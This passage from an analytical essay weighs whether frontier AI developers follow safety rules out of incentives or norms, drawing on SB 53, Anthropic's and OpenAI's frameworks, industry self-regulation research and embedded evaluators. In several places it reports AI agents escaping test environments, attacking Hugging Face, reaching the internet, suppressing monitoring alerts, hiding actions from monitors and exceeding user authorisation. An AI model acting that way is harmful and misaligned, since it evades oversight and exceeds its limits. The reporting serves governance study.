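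That $1 million penalty is tiny for a frontier developer. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, and at that rate the company takes in the amount of the penalty about every 26 minutes. By comparison, the AI Act's largest fine for providers of general-purpose models equals about eleven days of sales.

Legislators loosened the bill to meet opponents' objections, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

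Companies write the rules that SB 53 makes binding. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach. But this approach also gives a company that fears fines a reason to promise as little as possible, because each precise commitment is another it could break.

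Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a document for SB 53 separate from their existing policies. Anthropic, which had supported the law, published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's existing policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. Until then, outsiders judged its compliance by its older Preparedness Framework. Google and xAI had already published frameworks when the law took effect.

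A company that believed in its detailed policy might still keep it out of a legal filing so that it could improve the policy without asking lawyers whether each change was a breach. But one would also expect this under the external-incentives explanation, and a company appears to lose nothing by doing it.

The first accusation came within weeks, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

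OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the wording was not ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

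The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Without a ruling, it isn't clear that OpenAI broke the law, and an ambiguous sentence in its own policy is a weak basis for finding that it did. But the dispute does show that OpenAI read an ambiguous rule in the way that let it release on time. A company that accepted the rule's purpose would more likely have added the safeguards or explained beforehand why they were unnecessary.

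The second accusation requires less interpretation. In its May framework, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it one of three tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations that year.

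OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But that older framework does not assess the risk that humans lose control of a model, which is one of the four risks in the newer framework. Outsiders most wanted to see an assessment of that risk, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

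OpenAI was already testing the models, so the cost of the work doesn't easily explain why it published no tiers. It may have feared that a high tier would commit it to expensive safeguards or help people who wanted to sue. It may also have given the tiers to regulators privately or interpreted its own document differently. Whichever explanation is right, a possible fine of a few million dollars was not enough to make it publish them.

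SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta accused the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found.

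OpenAI has more to lose from the suit than from SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how the company works and to take any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). General laws like those behind the suit apply whether or not a state has passed an AI law. A developer with no market-access condition to meet therefore still faces legal risk, which makes the American cases a less clean comparison with Europe.

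xAI chose to fight a different California law. In December 2025 it sued to block a requirement to disclose training data, which it called a threat to trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It had rejected the copyright chapter of the EU's Code for similar reasons. In both places the company put up most resistance to disclosing its data, whether or not refusing could cost it a market.

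### Rewriting a promise under competition

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. This was the most demanding promise that any frontier developer had made. Version 3.0 of the policy allows for a delay mainly where Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, and relies more on published plans and risk reports.

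Gallagher reports two reasons that Anthropic gave. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If admitting that a model is dangerous means stopping work, the people testing it have a reason to find it safe. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

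The argument about competitors can be sincere. If Anthropic pauses and nobody else does, less careful companies may take the lead, and the world could end up no safer. Someone who cares about the outcome could therefore refuse to pause alone and still support a law that makes everyone pause.

Critics answer that Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise, and that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She thinks the original policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and that the remedy is minimum standards for all developers, with outsiders checking compliance.

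Both sides agree that competition made the promise too hard to keep. This counts against the idea that Anthropic had internalised a norm of pausing regardless of what others did. It may hold a weaker norm of pausing if others do too, but that is difficult to test because no government has created the conditions for it. In the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable risk to its business. Norms seem to have had more influence on what it would let customers do with its models than on whether it would risk falling behind.

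Other developers had earlier adopted policies that took competition into account. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

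The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every company measures its own risk against what is already on the market, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them, because each company that then matches it adds little risk. The industry can become less careful even while every company follows its own policy exactly. Under a market-access condition, a rival's carelessness would not excuse a company from meeting the condition.

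### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic gave up its pledge, both companies paused some of their work, although no law required them to. The table lists the events in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Fifteen US states demand answers from OpenAI |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training |
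| 22 August | News outlets report that OpenAI wants California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some higher-risk training |
| September | California opens an investigation and serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, and the company pauses training again |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
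| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

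OpenAI's second pause, which came after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws the agents found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

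Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised it to do.

Concern for safety, liability, customers and expected regulation could each explain some of this conduct. Liability fits the August pause well, because after July OpenAI could no longer claim that it had not foreseen such an attack, and a second one would have been far harder to defend in court. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that states were already pressing the company that month. But a company worried only about lawsuits would have published less. OpenAI released detailed reports on its failures, and Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company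 could suppress monitoring alerts. The company may have judged that hiding its failures would be worse for it if they came out.

Customers probably influenced the decision to shelve the release more than the decisions to pause training. Businesses that give an AI agent access to their systems need the agent to stay within its instructions, so a model that doesn't is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. But customers don't see training, and OpenAI kept selling the models it had already released. Another escape would have alarmed customers, but that is a more distant worry than a faulty product.

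Expected regulation is the explanation that best fits OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but by August it wanted the state to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that thinks a stricter law is coming may support it to influence the wording and bind its rivals. On 10 August, the EU had also gained the power to order interim measures. None of this required OpenAI to stop training for 11 days in September, although a voluntary pause might have made a compulsory one less likely.

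Concern for safety is most plausible as a motive for the start of the September pause. OpenAI stopped training at about the time of the incident and did not disclose the incident until several days later, so public criticism of it can't have caused the decision. But the company was already under investigation and must have expected the incident to become public. It also had a selfish reason to stop, because an agent that escapes its limits can damage the developer's own systems.

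The way the pause ended gives less support to the safety explanation. OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for weaknesses they had found in an earlier review.

Fear of another escape explains the pauses better than any of these motives alone, because an escape would have harmed other people and exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. The external-incentives explanation holds only if it includes such broader pressures, since no regulator had made a pause a condition of selling. The pauses slightly support the norms explanation, because the companies gave up training time. But they gave up weeks rather than a lead over their rivals, and did so after serious incidents.

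How much developers disclose from now on may reveal more about their motives. OpenAI's disclosures about its failures have supplied evidence for a lawsuit against it, and other developers can see that. The lawsuit should make companies' next reports shorter and more carefully worded if they published their earlier findings mainly to reassure regulators and customers. It should have less effect if they published because they thought the public ought to know.

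## What evidence from inside the companies can show

Outsiders could see that OpenAI stopped training for 11 days in September 2026, but not the argument that led to the pause. Minutes, emails and budgets might show whether managers talked about lawsuits or about people getting hurt. These records can also mislead, because companies produce many documents that have little to do with how they make decisions.

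### When documents and conduct separate

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how this can happen without anyone lying. Governments, investors and professions expect an organisation to have certain offices, plans and procedures. Adopting them brings the organisation trust and money whether or not they improve its work. Following them closely might disrupt the work, so the organisation keeps the procedures on paper, lets staff carry on as before and avoids checking too closely. Managers assume that their staff act in good faith, and outsiders assume the same of the managers. For example, a school may be strict about its timetable and its teachers' qualifications but rarely look at what happens in the classroom.

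A safety framework can similarly fail to guide releases. The people who wrote it may believe in it, and executives may believe that everyone follows it, while the people preparing a release have never compared their plan with the text. Symbolic compliance therefore does not prove that a company's managers are cynical, because they may sincerely hold a norm that nobody has turned into a working procedure.

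The chemical industry is a good test of how far companies' conduct can differ from their promises, because American law makes plants report their toxic chemical emissions. A gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984 and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with the public that every member had to adopt. Members that ignored the codes faced no explicit sanction.

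Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using data on about 3,600 plants. They weighted emissions by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Members polluted more than comparable firms at the start, and improved more slowly than non-members once the programme began. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later studied 3,278 plants over a longer period and estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Membership may have protected firms from pressure to improve. The plants reported their own emissions, but that could explain the result only if members reported much more honestly than non-members.

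*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines when companies' promises to police themselves change their conduct. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Under a federal policy, facilities that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves could receive lower penalties. Facilities were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it.

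Short and Toffel's findings support part of each explanation. Firms were more likely to keep their promises under surveillance, as one would expect if they respond to incentives, but a direct threat seems to have produced promises that firms cared less about keeping. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on firms' normative motives but can't replace enforcement.

The length of a company's safety framework, or how early it signed a code, is weak evidence of its conduct. Its past record is better evidence, and so is any sign that someone regularly compares its releases with its rules. A framework that a company wrote before any regulator threatened it deserves somewhat more trust than one it wrote to meet a deadline. King and Lenox could check companies' promises against the tonnes of chemicals they emitted, but there is no equivalent data for AI, so researchers have to look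 for signs in how AI companies make decisions.

### Eight indicators

The scheme below is for coding a single decision, such as whether to release a model, because a company may have different motives for different decisions. Many indicators will stay blank. For each of the others, the researcher records what happened, the date and the source, then marks it as favouring incentives, favouring norms or favouring neither. Two people should do this separately and compare their answers.

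| Indicator | If incentives explain compliance | If norms explain compliance | How a company could imitate a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release, and whether they have | Managers stop it when a penalty or lost sales threaten | Safety staff have stopped a release that was legal and profitable | Publicise the delay of a model that wasn't ready anyway |
| What happens when safety staff object | Managers act on objections that carry legal risk | Managers address the danger, and objectors keep their influence | Open a complaints channel and ignore it |
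| Budget and computing power promised and delivered | Spending follows legal duties and publicity | The team gets what the company promised, even in a shortage | Count ordinary product testing as safety work |
| Pay and promotion | Bonuses reward fast releases, or reward safety only after a scandal | People who delayed a release for good reason still get promoted | Add a safety target that everyone meets |
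| Reporting of breaches | The company reports what the law requires or what others will soon find | It reports breaches that nobody else would have found | Confess to minor breaches |
| Reasons in internal discussion | Staff cite fines, lawsuits and customers | Staff cite harm, even where no penalty applies | Teach staff to write with a court in mind |
| Order of tests and release date | Managers fix the date and fit the tests to it | The date moves if the tests need longer | Keep the planned date secret |
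| Changes to the rule | The company weakens a rule just before it would bind | It changes rules in advance and sometimes makes them stricter at its own expense | Hide a weaker rule among improvements |

The power to stop a release is weak evidence until someone has used it or had reason to. In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. A researcher who had read only OpenAI's description would have classified the board as a working check.

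Outsiders can more easily check whether a company delivered a promised budget, at least when staff speak publicly, as Jan Leike did about the computing power for OpenAI's superalignment team. This evidence is most informative when computing power is scarce, because a company with spare computers gives up little by lending some to a safety team.

Executive pay is hard to interpret as evidence of motive. In 2024, Microsoft tied a third of the individual-performance part of its senior executives' bonuses to cybersecurity. This probably made them take security more seriously, but a bonus is itself an incentive, so it can make executives act safely without changing what they value. Why Microsoft introduced the bonus is a separate question. It did so soon after a US government review board had blamed it for failures that let Chinese hackers read officials' email.

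Adding up the eight marks would be a mistake, as in the Bayesian examples earlier, because several can have the same cause. For example, a chief executive who worries about lawsuits could affect who stops releases, which breaches the company reports and what reasons staff write down.

### Reconstructing a decision from dated records

Process tracing is a method for finding out why a particular decision was made. Political scientists use it to study wars and treaties, and Jeffrey Checkel, whose work on persuasion came up earlier, is one of its main advocates. Researchers first write down what records should exist if each explanation is true. They then put the available documents in date order to establish who knew what at each point, because a reason that first appears after a decision can't have caused it.

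The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified tests of an explanation by what passing or failing them would prove. An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't confirm it. For instance, if fear of a fine led managers to delay a model, they must have known about the fine before they decided. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one barely weakens it. An email from before the decision that reads "legal says we'd be fined, so we wait" would be smoking-gun evidence that incentives drove the delay, but most decisions leave no such email.

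Researchers also have to consider who a document was written for. A memo to the board may present a commercial decision as a matter of safety, and staff who expect a lawsuit write more carefully. Private messages from before anyone expected trouble are usually the most candid.

### The release of GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is one of the better documented release decisions, although most of the inside information comes from reporters' interviews, not internal documents. Five months earlier, OpenAI had published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, which allowed a model to go on sale only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models*, an advisory group would review the test reports, the company's leaders would decide, and the board could reverse their decision.

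| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the framework |
| 13 May 2024 | It releases GPT-4o, the day before Google's annual developer conference |
| 17 May | Leike says publicly that safety had taken second place to products |
| June | Thirteen current and former staff of AI companies ask for protection when they raise concerns |
| July | The Washington Post reports complaints about the tests |
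| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the model's system card |

The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into about a week and had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One person told the newspaper that the company had basically failed at the process. A member of the testing team disagreed, saying that OpenAI had completed the tests but was rethinking how to run them. The company said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

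Most of the evidence concerns the order in which OpenAI tested GPT-4o and set its release date. If the party invitations went out before the tests, managers had chosen the date before seeing the results, as one would expect if they wanted to get ahead of Google. They could still have cancelled the party, and they may have been confident because GPT-4o resembled models that OpenAI had already tested. OpenAI wrote in the system card, as quoted in the forum post *gpt 4o system card*, that the independent groups METR and Apollo Research had added their assessments "following the text output only deployment".

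The scheme does not show who could stop the release. The framework gave that power to the leadership and the board, but there is no public record that anyone tried to use it. It is also not known what managers would have done after a bad result. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that an analysis after the launch had put the model above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card had rated the persuasion risk "medium", which the framework allowed. An internal message showing when managers learned of the later result and what they said about it would be more informative than everything else in the table.

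Staff objections are weak evidence against a norm. Leike's complaint covered a longer period than this launch, and he left. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, had lost hope that OpenAI would behave responsibly, according to Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees*. In a June letter, he and others asked companies not to enforce agreements that banned criticism and to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. Their requests suggest that staff did not already have safe ways to object.

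OpenAI evidently ran the tests, so its framework had some practical effect, but the record suggests that the tests had little influence on the release date. No market-access condition required them, because the AI Act's duties for such models began more than a year later. The case therefore shows how one developer behaved when competition put time pressure on its safety process. A researcher could compare it with a release made after fines became possible.

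### How far to trust each kind of record

Court exhibits are usually the best source, because they include documents that a company had to hand over and never meant to publish. A suit by authors against Anthropic produced a rare example of a company's internal reasons for a decision. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup quoted company records according to which Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". The wording suggests concern about penalties, but it relates to copyright, not safety, and the company may have had other reasons that nobody wrote down.

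*Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission, made public early emails between the founders and sworn testimony about the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, testified in 2025 about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of lying. He also recalled that Helen Toner, a fellow director, had responded to warnings that the company might collapse by saying that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. Her remark is an unusually clear statement of a norm overriding commercial interest, but she lost the dispute and left the board.

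Each side in a lawsuit chooses the documents that help its case, so the evidence depends on what the suit is about. Musk's lawyers were interested in money and control, and their exhibits include only scattered material on safety tests. Sworn statements are also made to support a case, including those in which Anthropic's executives estimated losses during the Pentagon dispute. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack may produce more relevant records because it is about safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general as alleging an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". The state will need documents about particular decisions to prove this allegation, which a court has not yet tested.

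Companies with publicly traded shares must also file reports with securities regulators, and shareholders can sue over false statements in them. The reports from Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta describe how they pay their top executives. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public in October 2026, when Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* mentioned possible major share offerings. A prospectus would probably reveal more about their spending and contracts than about their motives. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so a paragraph on dangerous AI would not show that managers worry about it.

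Outside investigators can check a company's account of an incident, within limits the company agrees to. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, which helps establish what OpenAI failed to prevent. But why managers had accepted weak safeguards is a separate question from why the agents attacked another company, and answering it requires records of decisions.

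Staff know things that no investigator sees, but they see only part of the company and may have grievances. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, so he was in a position to know, but outsiders can't judge the dismissals without seeing what the three had shared. Independent accounts of the same event from several employees, preferably with messages from the time, are much better evidence than one person's account.

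Company statements are the weakest evidence of motive, but they are useful for dates and for promises that someone can later check. Statements that damage the company's own interests deserve more trust, as when OpenAI published findings that California then used against it.

### What reviews and audits can establish

Someone with access to a company's internal information could supply much of the missing evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether a developer follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews. A compliance review does not assess whether the framework is any good, so a company with weak rules could pass easily.

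The reviewers could work from the framework as it stands or first turn it into a list of specific controls, such as "the advisory group received the test report before the release decision", and check each one. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information that they might use:

- Structural information shows how the company means to govern itself, for example in published policies and organisation charts.
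- Procedural information shows how it puts those policies into practice, as in internal reports.
- Operational information, including interviews with staff, shows whether people follow the procedures.
- Technical information comes from the models, code and monitoring systems themselves.

A review limited to organisation charts can't detect decoupling, because an organisation would keep those in order even if its practice differed. Even the least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues describe, in which an accounting firm examines structural information, would let a company announce that it had been reviewed. To assess the indicators above, reviewers would need at least interviews and internal reports.

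Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want something more thorough. Their auditors would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally, and would see training processes, governance records and how it allocates computing power. The last of these would show whether safety teams get what managers promised them. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

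| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems | The best current practice |
| 2 | Auditors see more non-public information and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Auditors take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

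Even good audits will for some time depend partly on the company's honesty. Auditors paid by the company also have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit reviewers' access. A reviewer may learn how to steal a model or may pass on a training method. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can log which files reviewers open and allow the most sensitive ones to be read only in a controlled room. But the training details that a rival would most like to see may also be the best evidence of how dangerous a model is.

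A favourable review would not show why the company complied, and the review may also change the conduct it measures. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance to rise partly because employees work more carefully when they anticipate an audit. That is a good reason to hold reviews, but it means that reviewers never see how the company behaves when it expects no review. They could get a closer view of this by examining, without notice, records from before the company agreed to be reviewed.

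Interviews can reveal more, because staff can explain who objected and what happened next. But staff may censor themselves if managers can find out who said what. To learn about motive, a reviewer would ask when managers scheduled a release, received the test results and heard objections, then compare this timeline with the reasons given in emails from the same days. Reviewers checking compliance don't need most of this information and seldom have permission to publish it.

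### What became of the promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI days later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent outside review.

OpenAI had already tried a small outside review of how it monitors its own agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system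 in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the researchers had no right to reveal what it had removed.

Publication soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have changed, at least towards some evaluators.

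On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their terms are narrower than those Anthropic gave METR.

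| Term | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records, agreed for each assessment |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, with others on request |
| Approval before publication | None | None, but Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
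| Redactions | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design | Confidential information in general |
| Explaining redactions | Allowed | Allowed |

METR's terms are unusual even among Anthropic's evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture and already runs a joint business group with it (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

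METR's first reports from this period show both the value and the limits of such access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company would be unlikely to publicize that disagreement itself. Uncertain measurement may be enough to explain the disagreement, but Holden Karnofsky's remark about pressure to find models safe suggests that such pressure is another possible explanation.

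A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which could be a safety reason, a commercial one or both. The removals seem broader than the limited categories announced in October, although the review may have run under separate terms. METR could at least tell readers that the evidence was missing, which it could not do after the summer pilot at OpenAI.

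OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). A researcher would look in those messages for the reasons behind a decision. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

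In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Apollo and METR will look for models that work against their developers, Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for such behaviour, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. METR's work at Anthropic has a similar gap. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) cautioned that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies.

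OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro read too much into this statement by taking it as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. California's lawsuit can't have prompted the programme, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts, and Transluce announced its part three days before the state sued. However, the state's investigation had been open since September, and Altman made his promise just after Anthropic made its own.

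The difference between the two companies slightly favours the norms explanation for Anthropic, which accepted a critical report that it could not block, though careful outside review also helps its reputation with customers. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within days and then delivered less, which looks more like copying a rival than acting on conviction, but two months is a short time to arrange access to trade secrets. By early December, OpenAI had released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra (*AI #197*). Transluce was only due to start its six weeks of work that month, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced a four-month assessment.

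OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027 that includes information on how test results affect release decisions. If Transluce can publish when OpenAI set each release date and when the test results arrived, outsiders will be able to check which came first. For GPT-4o, they had to piece together the order of events from interviews.
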